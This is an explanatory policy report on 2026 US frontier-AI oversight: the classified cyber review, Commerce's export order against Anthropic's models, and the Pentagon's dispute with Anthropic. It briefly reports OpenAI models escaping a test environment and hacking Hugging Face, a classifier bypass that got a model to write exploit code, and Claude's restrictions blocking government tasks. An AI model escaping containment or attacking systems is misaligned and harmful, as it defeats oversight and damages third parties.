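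Later in May the White House seemed to have settled on voluntary information-sharing, with the NSA likely to do the classified testing (Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*). It invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the signing, but Trump withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the withdrawal to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

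The order Trump signed in June was nearly identical. The one change Lennett identifies in the review itself is that developers would give the government access for up to 30 days instead of 90. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The executives' campaign therefore shortened the review but apparently did not change who would run it.

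### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three lead bodies 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers. The table's right-hand column covers the decision based on the test.

| Official | Designing the test and the framework | Determining which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
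| Treasury secretary | Leads | No named role |
| NSA director, for the defense secretary | Leads | Decides |
| CISA director, for the homeland security secretary | Leads | Consulted |
| National cyber director, for the White House chief of staff in the design work | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce secretary, through NIST's director | Consulted | No named role |
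| Other Defense Department officials | No named role | Consulted "as appropriate" |
| Director of national intelligence | No named role | No named role |

Commerce can therefore comment on how the test works, and Treasury helps lead its design, but the NSA director does not have to ask either department's opinion of a particular model. The national security side won May's dispute, though not in the way Cairncross had proposed, since the office where he wanted to put the testing has no named role in it.

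A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one above the classified threshold. For example, a developer might ask about a nearly finished model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the developer may learn the answer but not the reasons.

The order is ambiguous about who decides which models are reviewed. The three lead bodies are to "determine the threshold", but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, this gives the director the final word on the threshold but does not specify who applies it to each model. Most commentators assume that the director does both. On that reading, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the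 standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early. Press accounts often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release, but the order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's.

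OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, giving it to a small group of partners on June 26 and to everyone else 13 days later, on July 9. With a full government review beforehand, 43 days could have passed between giving the government the model and releasing it to the public. Sacks may still be right that companies need not lose time, if they use those weeks for testing and preparation they would have done anyway.

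The last clause of section 3 rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits under that section, but it doesn't limit officials' other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

### What a hacking test leaves out

Section 3 requires officials to measure only one danger, cyber capability. Biden's 2024 memorandum also assigned testing for biological, chemical and nuclear risks and for models acting on their own.

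The gap may be smaller in practice than the order's text suggests. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so one that could help someone make a pathogen would often cross the hacking threshold too. But section 3 does not tell officials to check a covered model for anything besides hacking. And a model trained mainly on biological data might be useless at hacking, and so never be covered.

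Loss of control is harder to classify, because a hacking test measures what a model can do when asked, not whether it will do it unasked. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that, by Hugging Face's count, the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions over several days. A cyber benchmark would probably have rated them as highly capable, but it would not necessarily have shown that they would leave the test environment.

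The review might also have come too late to prevent the breach, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and involved an unreleased model. Fortune's Nolan reported that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than earlier in training. A developer can use or test a dangerous model internally for months before that point.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

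The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies including those three, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Some smaller companies also attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Semafor found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Both reports could be true if officials included a few small firms.

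The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended or heard about the briefings. They say a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. One of Nolan's sources said the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order. However, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes covered models as having state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell which description is correct.

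Several officials, rather than a single agency, will run each review together, according to Nolan. Campus Technology reported on August 12 that the White House was still working out the roles of NIST and CISA in evaluating models. Trump had named CISA's director as one of the three leaders of the work more than two months earlier.

During a review, the model is to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" will have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would briefly restrict a company's internal use of its unreleased model, a restriction few earlier proposals included. The word could also refer to government employees, since the order calls for protections against insider risk when developers share their models.

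### Why open-weight models are exempt

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell reported that officials told companies they might include open models later.

On the day of the briefing, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). A review that slowed American open models could work against this goal. Such a review would do little about the leading Chinese open models, because their developers have no reason to seek US government approval. Axios quoted Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models.

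That is a good reason to deal with Chinese models by other means, but a weak reason to exempt American open models. Their developers could cooperate as easily as OpenAI or Google, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

Exempting open models might not help the American companies that make them. Some people in the industry told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models if those appeared to have government approval. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had a different complaint, according to TechCentral.ie. He wrote that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

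### The case for a voluntary and unpublished process

Cairncross defends the voluntary approach mainly on grounds of speed. He told the conference that regulation would strangle development and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. He wants a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly to problems. He has a point, because models now improve faster than agencies usually write rules. But the length of a review and the right to a written reason would not go out of date so quickly, so officials could set those by regulation and keep the tests flexible.

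According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged the difference, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

National security is a strong reason to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing the exact tests would show foreign hackers which abilities American officials worry about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

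Agencies routinely publish drafts and revised versions, so the fact that the document is changing is a weak reason to withhold it. Companies need to see changes to follow them, and an adaptable structure will not adapt well if its participants cannot check the current rules. Yet even the companies inside the process were "essentially relying on memory" of what officials had shown them, according to Axios' September report, *Scoop* (2026).

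### No criteria, no appeal and little real choice

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of published criteria. She points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. A developer can check a key's length before selling a product, but has no way to check a model against a classified threshold.

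AI has no measure quite as convenient. Computing thresholds like Biden's have known weaknesses, and De Mooy adds that adjustments after training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the limit. A test of actual ability avoids this problem, but the developer learns very late whether the model is covered. De Mooy suggests combining the two, with a public screen to warn developers, followed by classified tests.

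The order provides no way to challenge a designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label alone imposes no duty on a developer, but it would matter a great deal if Commerce treated it as grounds for an export restriction, or if insurers and large customers began asking about it.

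A developer also cannot know what happens when the 30 days run out. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says companies could apparently release a model over the government's objections but would risk legal and financial retaliation. De Mooy wants release to be the default then, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

Critics disagree about whether the program is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, said it was not really voluntary. Each could be right about different developers, since some have more to fear than others from export controls or the loss of federal contracts.

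The best evidence of pressure is the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his announcement with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). But cooperation isn't always a sign of coercion. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, long before the June export order, and Google said publicly in July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

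These cases all predate the framework, so they show only how the administration acted without written terms. The administration does not appear to have disclosed which models, if any, have since gone through the 30-day review.

### Efforts to see the text

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy of the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that it was a final agency decision and therefore an ordinary public record. The act lets agencies withhold classified and confidential commercial information, but they generally have to release the rest of a record if it can be separated. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. Stan reports that they argued in their letter that secrecy helped the biggest companies, which had seen the rules, while smaller competitors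 had to guess at them.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. There is no sign that the White House has released it since or that Trump has amended section 3.

Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House has not disclosed whether any foreign government can be a "trusted partner", and Britain did not respond when Axios asked about it for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If Britain's AI Security Institute does not qualify, or has to wait until the American review ends, developers could lose some of their best outside testing in the weeks before release, when they can still fix a model.

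## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on the voluntary review of new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use two models it had released that week. He relied on export-control law, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly applies to goods such as chips and machine tools. Other departments normally have a formal say in what BIS lets companies export, but had none in this decision.

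### How departments settle an export license

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to BIS for a license. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), which agencies still follow in amended form, gave the State, Defense and Energy Departments the right to review any application. A department that wants Commerce to deny a license has to cite the law and regulation that justify the denial. If a department does not answer within 30 days, Commerce treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes up through a fixed series of levels.

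| Step | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Commerce checks the application and sends it to the reviewers | 9 |
| Review | State, Defense and Energy recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce civil servant, decides | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
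| President | A department that lost the vote can appeal | 5 to appeal |

The steps add up to 90 days, Clinton's overall limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. (The clock stops for some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to supply more information.)

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1 percent of applications reached the committee and that departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions. That is 5 to 10 appeals per 10,000 applications. The chair works for Commerce but is supposed to act like a neutral judge. For "emerging and foundational technologies", however, Congress decided in 2018 that the committee would vote, which gives the other departments more weight.

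In an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that a specified export now needs a license. Other departments have no formal say in the letter and get one only if the company then applies for a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before publishing a broader rule.

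### Who has prevailed on chips

The big decisions about selling AI chips to China have also mostly happened outside the ladder. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May Trump's Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

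In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. By August Trump had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December he said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. There is no sign that either question reached him through the committees.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries instead of buying chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia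 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access* (2026)). Treasury has no role in the licensing ladder, but its involvement isn't improper, because the ladder settles applications, not rules. Still, agencies rarely credit others with writing their regulations. Either Treasury and the Council overrode Commerce, or Commerce wanted exporters to know that they were behind the rule.

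Export controls are also harder to enforce than to write. BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, yet by July it had gone nine months without adding anyone to its export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008. In November Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce its own controls (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)).

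### June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked requests resembling hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reprinted in the Miami Herald, 2026).

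Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for cloud customers, found a way around the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

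An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government had approved it. Both accounts could be true if one office cleared the model and another changed its mind after hearing from Amazon, but nobody has published a timeline that would settle the question.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of either model to a foreign national, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but gave no details. That night, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive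 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

The ban took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. It therefore cut off everyone, which Lutnick had not ordered. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was using the model at five o'clock and found it offline at eight. He said in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) that the administration must have known a total shutdown was the company's only option.

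On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Commerce on Monday, and the two sides met almost daily. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by June 26, but Commerce does not seem to have published any.

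On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the model with weaker safeguards came back first, presumably because Commerce could name every organization that would use it.

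On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, among other conditions. It had already promised to work with the government on standards and future releases.

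Anthropic said it would give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and supply computing power for government testing. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted more harmless coding work. The public does not know which of these promises Lutnick required or what would happen if Anthropic broke one. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

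### The statute and the regulation behind the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

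The statute supports Lutnick in one respect, because it lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control. But it applies these controls to technologies identified through an interagency process that involves Defense, Energy and State and includes a public comment period. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. If it had not, the first provision looks like a weak basis for the order. Section 744.22 requires no such process, but it concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

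Part of the order rested on deemed exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule normally exempts permanent residents, so Anthropic could not have known exactly whom it could serve even by checking every user's passport.

Deemed exports, however, involve the release of technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 receives neither the model's weights nor its code. The user sends a request to a data center, where the model runs, and gets back an answer. The main legal dispute is whether this counts as an export.

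In advisory opinions on comparable cases in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

Commerce does have a counterargument, because the law's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or produce a controlled item, and a model's answer can contain such information. The export regulations already cover some technology for building software that breaks into computers. If Fable 5 wrote that kind of material for a foreign user, the answer might be an export. This would justify controlling such answers, but Lutnick restricted every use of the model, including help with a cover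 letter. He also did not say which controlled items the model was supposed to help build. On the public record, his reading seems the weaker one for access to a hosted model, though it would be much stronger for sending the weights abroad.

The November chip rule does little to help him. In that rule, BIS addressed remote access by controlling the chips a company ships to a data center. It did not treat the customer's use of those chips as an export. BIS also deleted the only published control category for model weights, which it had never enforced.

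An American company with employees in Canada sued over the loss of Fable 5, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. A court could have settled that question, but Commerce withdrew the order soon afterward, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

### Who made the decision

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because is-informed letters don't require sign-off from State, Defense or Energy. Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, he said it came from "our evaluation of the risks". But when members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

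CAISI's role makes this answer puzzling. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results apparently had little influence. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the office that Kessler named as the government's assessor did not share the alarm behind the order. CAISI has not published its own account, and its findings are not binding, so Lutnick was free to disagree with them.

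Lutnick acted with other officials, even though there was no formal review. Transformer cites a Politico list of those involved in the first response, which included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, Kessler and several White House aides. The list had nobody from Defense, Energy or State, the three departments that review licenses. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. So Treasury helped settle both the Anthropic case and the November chip rule, although it has no formal role in licensing.

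If Anthropic had applied for a license, the reviewing departments would have had a say in the decision. Because Lutnick had classed the models as emerging technology, a disagreement among them might have gone to a vote in the Operating Committee. But the licensing system was built for named buyers and could not have processed individual licenses for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The only practical way to restore access was to negotiate with the people who had issued the letter.

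### The danger, and what Amazon had found

Lutnick had reason to worry. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters. If the filters had a serious hole, anyone with an account, including officers of a hostile intelligence service, could have had an exceptional hacking tool. Officials who had just heard about a hole could not be sure how large it was. Shutting off a hosted model is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. An official told Axios on the first day that the models had to stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government hardened its own systems.

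Later evidence suggests that the hole was small. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic names eight models that tried the single exploit, and all of them reproduced it, including its own lightweight Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached much the same conclusion in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He distinguished finding individual flaws, which many models can do, from working through an enormous program such as the Linux kernel for hours and combining several flaws into a working attack. Mythos is unusually good at the second task, and Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 do it. Stamos wasn't neutral either, since he had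 organized the open letter and works for an AI security company, but he also criticized Anthropic for exaggerating Mythos's lead over its rivals.

The government may have had intelligence that it could not publish, such as signs that a foreign intelligence service was already using the technique. But restoring worldwide access with a filter aimed mainly at the bypass Amazon had reported would be a strange response to such a threat. The reported conditions for lifting the order also do not include hardening government systems, which was the need cited on the first day.

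The order was also poorly matched to the danger, because as written it would have denied Fable 5 to a British hospital's security team while leaving the model available to an American criminal.

Some observers suspected a different motive. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta" against Anthropic, even if the bypass was a legitimate concern. Stamos thought officials had either panicked over something they did not fully understand or used it as an excuse to punish a company they disliked. The administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic makes a punitive motive plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and senior officials worked to get the models back online.

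### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on a limited basis, at the government's request, the same day that Mythos 5 became partly available again. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities in advance and told them which partners would get it.

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release to partners | Three days after public release | Before release |
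| How | License requirement | License requirement | Request |
| Access while restricted | None for two weeks, then approved organizations | None | A small group of partners known to the government |
| End of the restriction | June 30 | June 30, with access back on July 1 | July 9 |

The 13-day delay before OpenAI's public launch lasted almost as long as Fable 5's absence, but it did far less damage because customers did not lose a product they had started to rely on. Stamos thought the country was lucky that Fable 5 had been available for only a few days before it was pulled. He said that if the government had pulled an established model such as Opus 4.8, company systems around the world would have failed, because most firms have no tested backup.

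A request was the gentler method, but it left no order for a court to review. Officials also published no more criteria for GPT-5.6 than they had for Fable 5. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the model. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, which came close to stating the threat behind such requests. The June 12 letter was therefore useful to the administration even after Lutnick withdrew it.

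### Export control as a way to stop a model

Commerce can impose export controls within hours, without waiting for Congress. No other department has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market that quickly. If attackers were already using a model against hospitals, a legally doubtful order issued the same evening might be better than a sound one issued a month later.

But the letter stopped Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Law firms such as Greenberg Traurig now advise developers to consider whether they need controls that would let them do so (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A developer with such controls could comply with the next letter by blocking foreign nationals and still serve everyone else. Orders like this will therefore become less effective at stopping a model in an emergency as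 companies prepare better for them.

Export law would be even less suited to a model that acted outside its developer's control, because American employees could lawfully keep running it inside the company. An export order also could not recall open-weight models such as China's GLM-5.2, which came out four days after Lutnick's letter. Shanahan expected open models with the abilities of Anthropic's models within months.

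The controls may defeat their own purpose by encouraging foreign customers to adopt Chinese models. Stamos cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who argued that companies, especially those abroad, would now keep an open-weight model as a backup because Washington could cut off an American one without warning. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Some of these problems would shrink if developers knew the standard in advance. Stamos compared the episode with the grounding of a Boeing airliner, where the manufacturer knows which rule it has broken and what it must fix. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for worrying models under an existing temporary control category. This would give companies fair notice, although the controls would still depend on nationality. Reddie doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities at all.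 Anthropic says it would accept a power to block unsafe releases if Congress created it by statute with a fair process.

Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation meant more national security. Just Security had warned in June that, without broader safety rules, Commerce might have only private, one-off directives to use. The November rule did not change this, since it set no standard for models and removed the one category that had covered their weights.

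## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026, three months before Commerce's export order, the Defense Department tried to cut Anthropic off from government business after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. The department is a large buyer of frontier AI, and it acted under a legal power to exclude suppliers it considers a risk to national security.

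### Defense as buyer and judge

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office does much of its AI buying. In July 2025 the office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following month the department put the office under Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later both negotiated contract terms with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that called the company a security threat.

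Two statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier as a "supply-chain risk". Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. Section 4713 of Title 41 gives heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology more generally. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers before 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says no American company had ever received such a designation.

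In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress also told the secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, to write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it. It is unclear whether the committee has met, and its report to Congress is not due until January 31, 2027. The report would not give anyone power over AI developers, because the committee's subject is the department's own use of advanced AI.

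### The contract terms

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a relationship with no recorded security concerns. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

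In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would set the limits on Claude's use.

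On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced a boycott by military contractors.

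Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each measure barred

| Measure | What it barred | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | All federal use of Anthropic's products, with six months for some agencies to phase them out | California court: agencies acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
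| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | California court: unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's work as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | California court: unlawful |
| Section 4713 designation | Defense contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work | Appeals court: lawful |

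Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's boycott. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, they also told the court that under the section 3252 designation, contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. A contractor could even use an ordinary licensed copy to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told it not to.

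### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two places, because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first three measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

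Lin also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She took this to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the department's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, not from Michael. Lin did not order the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

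On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The statute also lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterward. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

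The different statutes explain much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin thought the government would not have punished a quiet refusal in the same way. Her reading seems right for the two posts of February 27, which attacked the company's ideology and went far beyond military contracts. The majority's reading is more plausible for the section 4713 exclusion, which is closer to a customer's ordinary refusal to do business.

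### Reliability against "just don't buy it"

The government's main argument is about reliability. Anthropic trains values and restrictions into Claude, and the appeals court noted that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The Pentagon cannot read a model's weights to find out what else it might refuse in the middle of an operation. The government also argues that elected officials and the law, not a company's terms of service, should decide how the military fights.

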